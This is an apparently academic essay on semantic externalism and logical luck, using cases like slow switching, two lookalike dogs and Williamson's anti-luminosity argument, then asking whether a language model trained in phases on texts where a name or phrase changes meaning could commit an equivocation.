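According to de Sá Pereira, Sorensen's answer to Boghossian depends on a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic equivocation. A textbook example of intrinsic equivocation is the argument that a thing's end is its perfection, death is the end of life, and therefore death is the perfection of life. "End" means a purpose in one premise and a stopping point in the other, and anyone who thinks about it can see this. An extrinsic equivocation depends on the reasoner's surroundings. Someone on a train might think "it is hot here", doze off, then think "it is humid here" and conclude that it is hot and humid here, although the two thoughts may be about different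 places. Internalists have to accept this example, because everyone agrees that what "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. Sorensen concludes that internalists and externalists are equally exposed to extrinsic equivocation.

De Sá Pereira objects that "water" is a different kind of word from "here", so Boghossian can concede the point about "here" and still insist on transparency for "water". This seems right, but the man on the train has still committed a very simple fallacy that introspection would not have revealed. Boghossian must therefore limit his claim that rational people can avoid simple fallacies, and justify where he draws the limit.

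### Two dogs

Faria thinks that stories about Twin Earth have distracted philosophers from how often ordinary reasoning depends on facts about the world. Suppose someone infers that Vanina must perish because everything must. The inference is good only if "Vanina" names someone, and the only Vanina Faria can think of is a character in a story by Stendhal. W. V. Quine made a similar point in 1953 about the rule that lets us infer "something is F" from "a is F", which works only if "a" names something. Faria extends the point to rules that involve a repeated name, as in the argument about Laura. We can't use logic to determine whether the name refers to the same person in both premises.

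In his main example, a man walking home stops at his neighbour's front yard to pet a golden retriever, and finds it very friendly. A couple of days later he sees a golden retriever in the same yard. He whistles and claps, but the dog keeps running about and ignores him. He concludes that there is a dog in the neighbourhood that is both friendly and restless.

But the neighbour breeds golden retrievers, and the man has met two dogs from the same litter. Harry is friendly and calm, while Barry is restless and rather unfriendly. There are no other dogs nearby, so the man's conclusion is false.

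Let *F* stand for "is friendly", *G* for "is restless", *a* for Harry and *b* for Barry. The man takes his argument to have this form:

1. *Fa*
2. *Ga*
3. So ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx)

Its actual form is:

1. *Fa*
2. *Gb*
3. So ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx)

The neighbourhood shows that the second form is invalid. *F* is true only of Harry and *G* only of Barry, so both premises are true, but nothing is both *F* and *G*.

Adding the premise *a* = *b* would make the argument valid, as it did in Stalnaker's example of the ships. Faria refuses to add it, partly because of the regress that Brown described. He also argues in *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability* (2021) that an identity can be a premise only if the reasoner can tell by reflection that he is thinking of the object in two different ways. The man never wondered whether he had met one dog or two. On each occasion he just thought "that dog". If he had thought of "the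 dog I met on Tuesday" and "the dog I met on Friday", he could have asked whether they were the same, and his answer would have been a premise.

More caution would not solve the problem either. Faria points out that someone who has met the same dog twice, but refuses to draw the conclusion in case there were two dogs, also fails to reason as he should.

Almost everyone agrees that which dog the man is thinking of depends on which dog is in front of him, so the case does not rely on moving him to another planet or on a disputed theory of content. For the same reason, it has less force against Boghossian, whose argument also covered general terms like "water". Someone who thinks that a name simply stands for its bearer might be happy to leave beliefs about particular things out of judgments of rationality. Faria replies that if externalism is also true of words like "water", the same kind of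 mistake is just more widespread.

### When ignorance is an excuse

Unlike Peter, the man in the yard could easily have avoided his mistake, since everyone knew that his neighbour bred golden retrievers. Peter had no such clue. By stipulation, the two planets in his story look exactly alike, so he has no ticket from Earth in his jacket pocket and no message from home on his answering machine. Faria thinks this is why both friends and opponents of externalism have been so eager to clear Peter of any error. They assume that ignorance always excuses a mistake, which is reasonable in Peter's case but false for most people.

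For example, suppose Faria leaves an empty glass on his desk and goes out for a haircut. When he returns, he finds a full glass there and concludes that the glass that was empty is now full. But he knew that the housekeeper often replaces a dirty glass with a clean, full one, and he should have taken this into account.

Lawyers and moral philosophers have long distinguished excusable from inexcusable ignorance. Faria quotes an imaginary exchange by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which someone pleads that he just didn't think and is told that he ought to have thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses what he takes to be a light switch and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. His ignorance seems to excuse him, but most philosophers think it does not if he was to blame for it.

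Faria therefore keeps the principle that people ought to do only what they can do, but he interprets "can" more broadly. A homeowner who does not know that her ceiling is about to collapse cannot, in one sense, prevent the accident. Yet she could have had the ceiling inspected and then prevented it. Similarly, the man in the yard could have avoided his fallacy by asking his neighbour a question. Peter could not have taken any comparable step, so he is not to blame for equivocating, though this excuse does not make his argument valid.

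Faria admits that he has not worked out exactly when ignorance is inexcusable. This matters in practice because people could have avoided almost any mistake by making enough inquiries. To judge whether their ignorance was inexcusable, we would need to know how likely the mistake was, how much it mattered and how hard it was to check.

His account also raises a doubt about how much luck matters. Suppose the man had met Harry both times, and Harry had been restless the second time. The man's argument would then have been valid, but he would have been just as careless about the neighbour's other dogs. Luck determines whether his carelessness leads to a fallacy, as it determines whether the driver at the red light hits anyone. But we blame him for the carelessness, which he could control. García-Ramírez (2024), in *La práctica del lenguaje, el contenido y la racionalidad sin garantías*, makes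 a related criticism. He accepts that our inferences are vulnerable to luck, but denies that this is enough to show that people can be responsible for what they do not control. The example of the two dogs does not show it either. A clear example would be someone who deserved blame for an equivocation he could not have discovered. Peter is not such an example, because Faria excuses him.

### Whether univocal reasoning is always empirical

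If reflection can't rule out equivocation, it may seem that nobody ever knows a priori that they are reasoning univocally. Ruth Millikan accepts this conclusion. As Struble presents her view, univocal reasoning could be a priori only if content were transparent, which it is not, so our warrant for univocal reasoning is always empirical. On this view, even Peter's sister, who has never left Earth, relies on experience when she concludes that there is water in two lakes. To be warranted, she needs evidence that she has kept track of the same liquid, much as the man in the yard would need evidence that he had kept track of the same dog.

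Millikan's view fits the example of the two dogs well, because the information the man lacked was plainly empirical. It is harder to accept for mathematics. Someone who mentions a number twice in a proof does not seem to need evidence that she is still thinking of the same one.

Struble rejects Millikan's first premise, arguing that an ability can provide a priori warrant even if it fails in abnormal surroundings, a principle Struble calls translucency. Millikan does seem to need a further argument, because the fact that reflection sometimes fails to reveal an equivocation does not show that reflection is never enough. Similarly, our eyes sometimes mislead us in ways we cannot detect by looking harder, but we don't conclude that nobody ever knows anything by looking.

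### Williamson's argument against luminosity

Boghossian's argument assumes that people have a special kind of access to their own thoughts. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the British philosopher Timothy Williamson gives a general argument against assumptions like this. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. He argues that hardly any condition is luminous, and that even familiar ones like feeling cold are not. Struble observes that the transparency of content is very close to luminosity.

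Suppose that a woman feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays attention to how cold she feels. Divide the morning into milliseconds, and let *C*ᵢ mean that she feels cold at moment *i*, and *K*ᵢ that she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold. If feeling cold is luminous, then:

1. If *C*ᵢ, then *K*ᵢ.
2. If *K*ᵢ, then *C*ᵢ₊₁.
3. *C*₀, since she feels cold at dawn.
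4. So *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on until noon.

Step 1 is luminosity, the claim that whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know it. Step 2 is that if she is in a position to know she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Step 2 holds because knowledge has to be reliable. She cannot notice a change in a single millisecond, so she is almost exactly as confident at one moment as at the next. If she no longer felt cold at the next moment, her confidence at the first would be too unreliable to count as knowledge. Repeating the two steps from a moment when she feels cold leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, but by then she feels hot. Williamson therefore rejects step 1, which means that at some moment she feels cold and is not in a position to know it.

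The argument applies to any condition that people can enter or leave gradually, and slow switching is gradual. Peter's word "water" refers to H₂O on his first morning on Twin Earth and to XYZ forty years later, with no noticeable change from one day to the next. So Peter could not always know whether his word had changed its content, even if introspection were far more powerful than it is.

Williamson also concludes, in a remark García-Ramírez quotes from Faria's book, that a person can be rationally required to do something without being in a position to know that they are required to do it. This removes one reason for thinking that Peter's fallacy can count against his rationality only if he can detect it.

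But Williamson's argument does not fully explain Peter's situation. It shows that people can lack knowledge near a borderline, such as the moment when the woman stops feeling cold. By noon she is far from it and knows that she feels hot. After forty years Peter is also far from any borderline, and he still can't tell. Boghossian could therefore limit transparency to clear cases, and Peter would still be a counterexample to the combination of externalism and transparency.

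### What is in the head

De Sá Pereira has held two different views about how much of our reasoning depends on luck. In 2019 he drew a more radical conclusion than Sorensen or Faria. Putnam had said that meanings are not in the head, and de Sá Pereira added that reasoning is not in the head either, only logical and formal abilities are. On this view, which piece of reasoning someone carries out depends partly on its logical form and partly on how the reasoner is related to his environment and to other speakers. Peter has the ability to apply a general rule to a particular case and tries to use it, but which argument he ends up making depends on where he has lived.

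De Sá Pereira also denied that Sorensen's two kinds of equivocation are sharply distinct. He imagined two communities of English speakers who have never met. In one, "end" means only an aim, and in the other it means only the completion of something. A man grows up in the first community and moves to the second without noticing the difference in usage. He remembers his father telling him that a thing's end is its perfection. After adopting the local usage, he learns that death is the end of life, and concludes that death is the perfection of life. He has committed the textbook fallacy, but he can't discover it by reflection.

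This example shows that the same words can express either kind of equivocation. The distinction still seems to hold, because an ordinary English speaker can separate the two meanings of "end" by thinking about them, and the traveller can't. De Sá Pereira replies that Sorensen cannot draw the distinction this way without judging rationality by what is inside the individual's mind, which Sorensen opposes. But externalists can accept that two people differ in what they can work out, without making that difference their whole account of rationality.

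De Sá Pereira changed his mind about Peter's rationality in *The Role of Externalism in Unsafe but Rational Reasoning* (2024). He still holds that sound reasoning depends on logical luck, but denies that externalism threatens anyone's rationality. He now accepts the hidden premise that he had earlier found hard to believe, and argues that Faria makes reasoning too intellectual by requiring reasoners to recognise their premises through reflection.

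One of De Sá Pereira's examples is a three-year-old who cries on Monday and again on Friday. The child's mother comforts him the first time and his nanny the second, but he thinks it was his mother both times and concludes that she loves him. De Sá Pereira thinks accusing the child of equivocating would make no sense. He holds that the child has mistaken one woman for another, and that we should credit the child with the tacit premise that the nanny is his mother, even though the child is too young to reflect on his concepts.

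He also cites an experiment with paper wasps by Tibbetts and colleagues (2019). The researchers trained wasps to tell apart neighbouring stimuli in a series of five, A to E, and then tested them on B and D, which they had not seen paired in training. The wasps chose B more often, which suggests that they had combined what they had learned about separate pairs. This resembles the inference from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C" to "A is greater than C".

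The wasps are good evidence that animals can do something like reasoning without reflecting on it, but weaker evidence for hidden premises. A wasp that learns about C from two different pairs has to treat C as the same stimulus each time, but it doesn't have to represent the fact that C is C. It may just rely on the match, as Faria says the man in the yard does.

### The lucky twin and the unlucky twin

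The strongest intuition against logical luck is that internal duplicates have the same capacity to reason. Suppose Peter has an internal duplicate who never left Earth. The duplicate remembers playing in water as a child, looks at a glass of water, and concludes that the glass holds the liquid he played in. His argument is valid, but Peter's is not. In a 1992 passage that Faria quotes, Boghossian says it is implausible "in the extreme" that two such people differ in their capacity to reason.

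A defender of logical luck can agree. Two drivers may be equally skilful and careful even though only one hits a dog, and two thinkers may have the same capacity to reason even though only one produces a valid argument. John Collins (2008), whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Citations of Logical luck*, calls a logical error that is not the thinker's fault a "brute logical error". The disagreement is then about whether "rational" describes the capacity or the result.

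The dispute is substantive because Boghossian wants to use rationality to explain what people do as well as to evaluate them. Peter and his duplicate reach for their glasses in the same way and give the same reasons, so a difference in rationality between them would explain nothing about their behaviour. Faria can evaluate their arguments differently, but he needs another notion, such as their shared capacity, to explain why they behave alike.

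*Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) gives an everyday version of the case. In American English "billion" means a thousand million, but in some other English-speaking communities it has meant a million million. Suzy belongs equally to an American community and to an Australian one that uses the larger meaning, and she doesn't know exactly how much a billion is. In Australia she reads that the US national debt is 13 billion dollars. Later, in America, she reads that Bill Gates is worth 53 billion dollars. Both statements are true as written. She concludes that Gates could pay off the debt, but the debt is about 245 times his fortune.

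If both communities had used the smaller number, Suzy could have had the same experiences without equivocating, because what she read in Australia would have been false. So whether she commits a fallacy depends on how other people use a word. We would hesitate to call her illogical, but the paper suggests that she deserves some reproach for not checking, which makes her more like the man in the yard than like Peter.

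Reproach of this kind bears on a traditional argument for judging rationality from the inside. According to that argument, people can be to blame for being irrational, but it would be unfair to blame them for something they could not see from their own perspective, so how rational they are must depend only on how things appear to them. Karl Bergman reverses this argument in *Internalism and culpable irrationality* (2024; abstract on PhilArchive). He argues that if rationality depended only on how things appear to the thinker, nobody could ever be to blame for being irrational.

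Someone is to blame for an irrational belief if he knows that it is irrational and adopts it anyway, or if he doesn't know but ought to. It is hard to see how anyone could adopt a belief while fully recognising that it was irrational. And if everything that made it irrational were plain to him, he could not be ignorant of its irrationality. An externalist has no such difficulty explaining blame, since there are many facts that a person ought to have checked.

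Boghossian can reply that he claims only that people *can* know whether two thoughts share a concept, and they may fail to use this ability. The pundit could have noticed his contradiction, and we can blame him for not stopping to think. So Bergman's conclusion is most convincing if whatever people can discover by reflection is also obvious. Even if Bergman is right, his argument supports Faria's verdict on the man in the yard and has little bearing on Peter, whom nobody blames.

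### What remains of a priori logic

Like Pérez Otero, Faria distinguishes knowing that a pattern of inference is valid from recognising that a particular inference is valid. Externalism does not affect the first kind of knowledge. Peter can know a priori that *if* his two uses of "water" have the same content, his conclusion about the glass follows from his premises. But he can't establish by reflection whether they do have the same content, and so whether his own reasoning has the form he knows to be valid.

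Logicians can ignore this problem because they decide what their symbols stand for. Faria cites David Kaplan's remark that, when someone argues aloud, a long premise takes time to say and may have become false before the speaker reaches the conclusion. Even "*P*, therefore *P*" could then appear to lead from truth to falsehood. This can't happen in a logic textbook, because the author evaluates the whole argument in one fixed context, but people reasoning about the world can't stipulate that their context stays fixed.

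Faria thinks people usually know by reflection that their own inferences are valid, but that this knowledge depends on what John McDowell calls "a courtesy by the world". Peter's sister has the same logical ability as Peter, and her circumstances happen to be favorable. But she has no guarantee that she would have noticed by reflection if they had not been.

A thinker may also make a valid inference without knowing that it is valid. Suppose again that the man in the yard met Harry both times. His conclusion is true and his argument is valid, but he could so easily have met Barry the second time that he does not seem to know that it is valid. Thinking harder about his premises would not help him, and he would have to ask his neighbour how many dogs there are.

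## What must be true for a model to equivocate between training phases

Peter acquires a second concept because someone moves him. Nobody can move a language model to Twin Earth, but developers can train it on one body of text and then on another in which a familiar word stands for something else. Suppose that in the first phase of a model's training, the name "Corvin" appears only in articles about a chemist who discovered a blue dye. In the second phase it appears only in articles about someone else, the mayor of a small port. Neither set of articles gives a first name, a date or any other detail that would show that there are two people. Later, a user asks whether any politician has ever discovered a dye, and the model produces this argument:

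- Corvin discovered a blue dye.
- Corvin is the mayor of a port.
- So someone who discovered a blue dye is the mayor of a port.

If each line is about the person in the articles it came from, the premises concern two people and the conclusion doesn't follow, even though the argument seems to have the same valid form as the one about Laura. If we also suppose that no mayor has ever discovered a dye, the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

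Boghossian thought that names were a poor test of externalism, so it helps to have a case with a general term. American handbooks of procedure use "table a motion" to mean setting it aside, while British councils use it to mean putting it forward for discussion. Suppose a model learns the term from American handbooks in one phase and reads British council minutes in the next. It then produces:

- Whenever members table a motion, they set it aside.
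- The council tabled the motion on parking.
- So the council set the motion on parking aside.

Each premise is true as its writers meant it, but the conclusion is false. A real model's first training phase would probably include both uses of such a common term, so the case is more realistic for rarer technical words that two laboratories or two companies use differently.

Experiments can show whether models join facts in this way. Whether they would be equivocating if they did depends on four conditions:

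1. The model's words or internal states have content.
2. That content depends on something that can differ between training phases.
3. The old content survives beside the new.
4. The model's step from premises to conclusion counts as an inference.

If the model's words have no content, their content can't change from one line to the next. If nothing that fixes content differs between the training phases, "Corvin" has the same content in both premises. If the old content is gone, both premises are about the mayor, and the argument is valid but has a false premise. If the last step isn't an inference, the model has only written three sentences in a row, so it hasn't reasoned badly.

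The philosophers who have asked whether models' words refer were not writing about Corvin, so applying their accounts to a switch between training phases is an extrapolation. They might not accept every step.

### Whether a model's words have content

A sceptic may think that a model trained only on text cannot refer to anything, because it has never met a mayor or seen a dye. Ants that happened to trace the letters "Corvin" in the sand would not be referring to anyone, and the model's output may seem no different. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the text a model learns from has a history which the ants' tracks lack. They imagine Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when he reads a sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about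 Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke can refer to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model that learned from the same sentence could refer to Peano too if it also counts as part of that community, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that this quick argument for models fails because a word's history does not generally ground its reference. The objection draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case rather than another. History may well explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. If that is the problem, it affects the first condition more than the second. An equivocation over "Corvin" requires the name to stand for the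 chemist rather than the mayor in one line, and history could still determine that if something else explained why the model's words refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more sweeping denial in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models lack those intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is. They think most people would judge her statement false, so what she meant by "bat" determines what she said, even though her hearers would naturally take her to mean the sports kind.

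Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model cannot have even an unspoken intention of this sort. Before the network processes text, software cuts it into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each a number. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and they see no way for the network to register that its numbers stand for language.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts that models have no intentions but argues that they can refer without them. Saul Kripke required people who pick up a name to intend to use it as others do, to exclude cases like that of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. Koch argues that any mechanism that keeps later uses in line with earlier ones would also exclude such cases. Training is such a mechanism, because it makes a model use words as they are used in its training texts. Koch adds that a borrowed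 name keeps its reference unless the speaker decides to use it differently, and a model can't make that decision.

Koch's reply is convincing for a name that refers to one person in the texts. Its implications for "Corvin" are less clear, because a model that uses the name as it is used in its texts must use it for two people. A human speaker's intention would normally determine which of them a sentence was about. If a model has no intentions, something else must determine this, such as the history of the particular fact it is reporting.

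If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model cannot equivocate, but its user can still form a false belief. They hold that readers give a model's output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. A user who read the argument about Corvin that way would naturally take the name to stand for one person in both lines. The user would then reason validly from a false premise to the false conclusion that a mayor had discovered a dye.

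### What a new phase could change

Theories of content disagree about what makes a word or an internal state stand for one thing and not another. The table applies four of these theories to "Corvin".

| What fixes the content | What a new phase could change | The name after both phases |
|---|---|---|
| The name's history among the writers of the training text | Which person that history leads back to | Can stand for the chemist in one sentence and the mayor in another |
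| The function for which training selected an internal state | The function | Depends on whether one state has both functions |
| The match between the model's internal map and the world | The map | Has one content, unless the map has two places for it |
| The inferences in which the name takes part | The inferences | Has one larger role, unless the model keeps two roles apart |

If the model's words inherit their reference from the writers of its training text, the switch can be immediate. Unlike Peter, who must build up a new practice over years, the model can borrow the connection that the writers of the second set of articles have already established between "Corvin" and the mayor. Luke needed only one sentence to make his switch. The model can also borrow the British sense of "table a motion" from the clerks who wrote the minutes, since they already used the phrase that way.

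Some causal theories would make the change slower. Koch describes Gareth Evans's view that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have applied a similar idea to AI systems. If a model reads a hundred articles about the chemist and then thousands about the mayor, at some point the mayor becomes the main source of what the model has stored under "Corvin". From then on, "Corvin discovered a blue dye" would be a false statement about the mayor, and the argument would be valid. This corresponds to replacement in Peter's case.

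Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the consequences of such a view absurd. If a famous boxer were the dominant source of the information a model stored under the name "Muhammad", the model would be referring to the boxer even when it told some other Muhammad his credit score. A defender could reply that the name refers to the source of the particular information being reported, not of everything stored under the name. But then the chemist is the source of the fact about the dye and the mayor is the source of the fact about the port, so the two premises are about different people again.

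**Functions acquired in training.** In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) hold that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it. A causal connection alone isn't enough. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, partly because smoke can't misrepresent fire. A state gets its function from selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it, and training can similarly preserve an internal state because the state helps the model succeed.

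Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can have functions that concern the world. They rely mainly on fine-tuning in which people prefer factually accurate answers, since accuracy depends on the world. They rely less on next-token prediction because it might seem to give states only functions that concern text, but they argue, more cautiously, that it is sometimes enough by itself. A model trained only on lists of Othello moves developed internal states that track the position on the board. When researchers altered those states to represent a piece as the other player's, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal in the new position.

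On this account, a new training phase could clearly create new functions. Suppose an internal state helped the model predict articles about the chemist, and later training kept or adjusted it because it also helped with articles about the mayor. The state may then have gained a second function, or a new function may have replaced the old one. Selection usually takes more than one example, so this would be slower than inheriting a name. If training instead produced a separate state for each person, each state could keep its own function.

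Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks that making content depend on training history leads to absurdity. Suppose one company fine-tunes a copy of a model to be non-sexist, another fine-tunes a second copy to be socialist, and the two copies happen to end up with the same weights. Søgaard asks whether identical outputs from them would mean different things.

But an externalist already accepts that Oscar and his double are alike inside and mean different things by "water". The same could happen with "Corvin". Developers somewhere else could have the same two sets of articles, letter for letter, but written about one person, a chemist who became a mayor. If they start from the same weights and train in the same way, they will get an identical model, but its argument about Corvin will be valid, while the original model's will not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar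 case, in which a community writes the same sentences as English speakers but means something wildly different by them, and a model would plausibly learn the same weights. They take this as evidence that a model's output is not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can agree and add that the output may still have a meaning, even if nothing inside the model is sensitive to it.

**Internal world models.** Søgaard also considers the view that a model's words refer because the relations between its internal representations resemble relations in the world. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that we can treat as a position in a space. Words in two languages are often arranged so similarly that researchers can match the vocabularies without a dictionary. Similar matches between words and images suggest that the resemblance extends to the things that words stand for. A "world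 model" in this sense is a map of how concepts are related, broad enough to cover much of everyday life.

Training on British minutes could move "tabled" on such a map from near "postponed" to near "proposed". But if the map has only one place for the word, the word has the same content in both premises, whether that content is the new one or a mixture. To equivocate, the model would need two places for the word. The difference in content would then also be a difference inside the model, so the model would be less like Peter and more like someone who uses "rabbit" in two senses.

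Søgaard thinks internal maps naturally fix the content of colour words, while chains of communication more naturally fix the reference of proper names. On that view, what we should say about "Corvin" depends mostly on inheritance, though the same may not be true of "tabled".

**Inferential role.** According to another family of theories, a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a version by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful though no such machine exists. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) proposes applying to language models the theory of the philosopher Robert Brandom, which also gives weight to the norms language users hold one another to.

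A second phase would change the role of "Corvin" by adding an inference from being Corvin to being a mayor. Millière and Buckner mention the problem of holism, which is that if every inference contributes to meaning, a change to any inference threatens to change the meaning of every word. Every training step would then alter every content. But this would not make the model equivocate, because it has only one set of inferential roles by the time it produces its argument, and both premises draw on that set. For "Corvin" to change its meaning between the premises, the model would need to keep two separate roles for the name. If the role depends on the norms of a community, as on Brandom's view, the two sets of articles might supply the two roles, and the result would be closer to inherited reference.

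Coelho Mollo and Millière think inferential role can explain the content of very few words, mainly logical ones such as "and". If so, it cannot explain who "Corvin" refers to. An equivocation is therefore easiest to produce on the inherited-reference account, which also requires the least of the model.

### Overwriting and retention

Each phase of training adjusts the same weights, and an adjustment that makes "mayor" more likely to follow "Corvin is a" may make "chemist" less likely. If this effect is strong enough, the model can no longer produce the premise about the dye. It might still answer the user's question wrongly for some other reason, but it couldn't equivocate by combining the two facts.

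Developers sometimes train a model in a way that limits such losses. Arai and Tsugawa give the formula for a common method of fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce responses that people would prefer. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, training increases the average value of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

Here *r* is a score for how much people would like the response. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the model before this phase, and *β* sets how heavily that movement counts against the score. A large *β* keeps the new model close to the old one, which preserves much of what the old model could do, perhaps including its ability to report that Corvin discovered a dye. But this formula is used in preference tuning, and a model would more probably learn about a new Corvin through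 continued pretraining, which need not include such a penalty.

A model could also keep the weights that produce a sentence while the sentence's content changes. It could go on producing "Corvin discovered a blue dye" just as confidently after the name had come to stand for the mayor instead of the chemist. Like Peter's memories on the replacement view, its reports would have changed their content without any loss of stored information. The third condition therefore requires both that the model can still report the old fact and that the report is still about the chemist. Experiments can test the first requirement, but whether the second is met depends on the theory of content.

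Koch's account supports the view that a name's earlier reference survives later training, because it lets a borrowed name keep its reference until someone decides to use it differently. Evans's view counts against survival if we consider all the information stored under the name together. If a state's content depends on its function, the result depends on whether later training preserved the state because it did its old job.

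### One token with two histories

Even if the model retains both facts, we may doubt that one token can have two contents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if "Muhammad" has many causal sources in the training text, there may be no dominant one, in which case the model's representation of the name refers to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which may make its reference highly indeterminate, but they say the same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale.

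As Millière and Buckner explain, a model starts with a generic vector for each token, then revises it layer by layer using the surrounding text. "Corvin" can therefore end up with one vector in a sentence about dyes and a different one in a sentence about a town council, so the model can have two internal states for the same token. Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is that a model represents a word by the same vector whatever it means, so that "bat" has one vector for both the animal and the sports equipment, but this is true only of the first stage of processing.

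But if the two states were entirely separate, the model would be unlikely to combine the facts, just as few people would conclude that Henry the coward has long ears. A model in Peter's position would have stored the two facts with their different histories, and would then connect them because both involve "Corvin".

This suggests attaching content to the stored facts instead of the token. We could ask what the model would have produced without one of the training phases. Without the first set of articles, it would not have produced "Corvin discovered a blue dye", and without the second, it would not have produced "Corvin is the mayor of a port". Each sentence depends on texts about only one person, which is a good reason to say it is about that person. This reason is missing when both sets of articles support a sentence. If both the chemist and the mayor live by the sea, "Corvin lives by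 the sea" may be about neither in particular. So a single name can have determinate content in some of a model's sentences and not in others.

In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the wider question of what in an AI system has content. It could be the underlying model, a planning component, or a whole system that includes external memory and other tools. For example, a system that looked up the second Corvin in a database could combine facts with different histories without a second phase of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be "alien", meaning that they don't match human concepts.

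One such content would be "someone whom the texts call Corvin". With *C* for "has the name Corvin in the texts", *F* for "discovered a blue dye" and *G* for "is the mayor of a port", the argument would become:

1. ∃x(Cx ∧ Fx)
2. ∃x(Cx ∧ Gx)
3. So ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx)

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, but no content changes during the inference. The model would have committed an ordinary logical fallacy, like someone who reasons that because some Canadians are blonde and some Canadians are dentists, some blonde people are dentists. The same would hold if "Corvin" applied to anyone who was either the chemist or the mayor. To infer from a false conclusion about Corvin that the model has equivocated, we also need to know that its content was specific enough to pick out one person in each premise.

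### Whether the model can commit a fallacy

A parrot that recited the argument about Corvin would not be reasoning fallaciously, and some researchers think much the same is true of certain models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, discuss base models, which have been pretrained but not trained afterward to follow instructions. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, whether or not the text is correct. Good textbooks contain wrong answers, followed by explanations of the mistakes. A base model that continues a question with an incorrect answer may be imitating such a passage, so we can't assume it was trying to answer correctly.

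Chan and colleagues support this with an experiment on two kinds of prompt:

- *Valid:* If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
- *Invalid:* If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

A model could complete both sets of premises by finding the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. This simple rule for continuing text gives "Sam made dinner", which follows from the first set, and "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow from the second. Chan and colleagues made 7,600 prompts of each kind, using different names and activities, and gave them to 13 base models. Most of the models usually completed both kinds as the rule predicts. A few did so less often, largely because they garbled the wording, for instance by writing that Ann had dinner. Chan and colleagues conclude that the valid answers were not evidence of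 logical reasoning and that the invalid ones were not real fallacies, because calling them fallacies assumes that the models were aiming at validity.

If this is right, a Corvin model trained only by two phases of pretraining cannot equivocate in Boghossian's sense. It may output the argument because arguments of that form are common in its training text.

The claim may be too strong for some kinds of text. Millière and Buckner warn that training a model to predict tokens does not show that it does nothing else. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it may acquire because they improve its predictions. If pretraining on mathematics preserved a procedure because it led to correct results, an incorrect result could be a failure by that procedure's own standard. But this requires text in which correctness helps prediction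 fairly consistently. Chan and colleagues found deliberately flawed reasoning even in material developers had selected for quality, so general pretraining probably does not set a standard of validity for everything a model writes.

As they say themselves, their reason for excusing base models does not extend to models that developers have trained to answer correctly. Instruction tuning uses examples of successful responses and special markers to show where a response should begin, and reinforcement learning can reward correct answers directly. Because this training is meant partly to produce correct answers, it is fair to count a wrong answer as an error. A third phase could therefore change the status of the argument about Corvin. After two phases of pretraining, the argument would be a plausible piece of text. If developers then rewarded the model for correct reasoning, the same three sentences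 could be a failed attempt to answer the user's question.

A fallacious inference requires more than an error. Boghossian holds that people who make an inference must take their premises to support their conclusion. Models may be unable to meet this requirement, which Millière and Buckner discuss as his "Taking Condition". If it requires beliefs, and models have none, then models make no inferences, however much developers have rewarded them for being right. Boghossian's theory of inference would then imply that his argument about externalism doesn't apply to models.

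Many philosophers reject such accounts because they would also exclude animals and much unconscious human reasoning. An alternative is to ask whether a process depends on its particular subject matter. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on having learned that phrase, whereas *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if *P* then *Q*" and "*P*" to "*Q*", works the same way for any *P* and *Q*. A model that had merely memorised a sentence about a mayor who discovered a dye would not be inferring it. But if the model joined any two facts involving the same name, it would be using a general procedure, much as people do when they trade on identity. That procedure would normally lead from truths to truths, because most such pairs of facts in the model's training text do concern one person.

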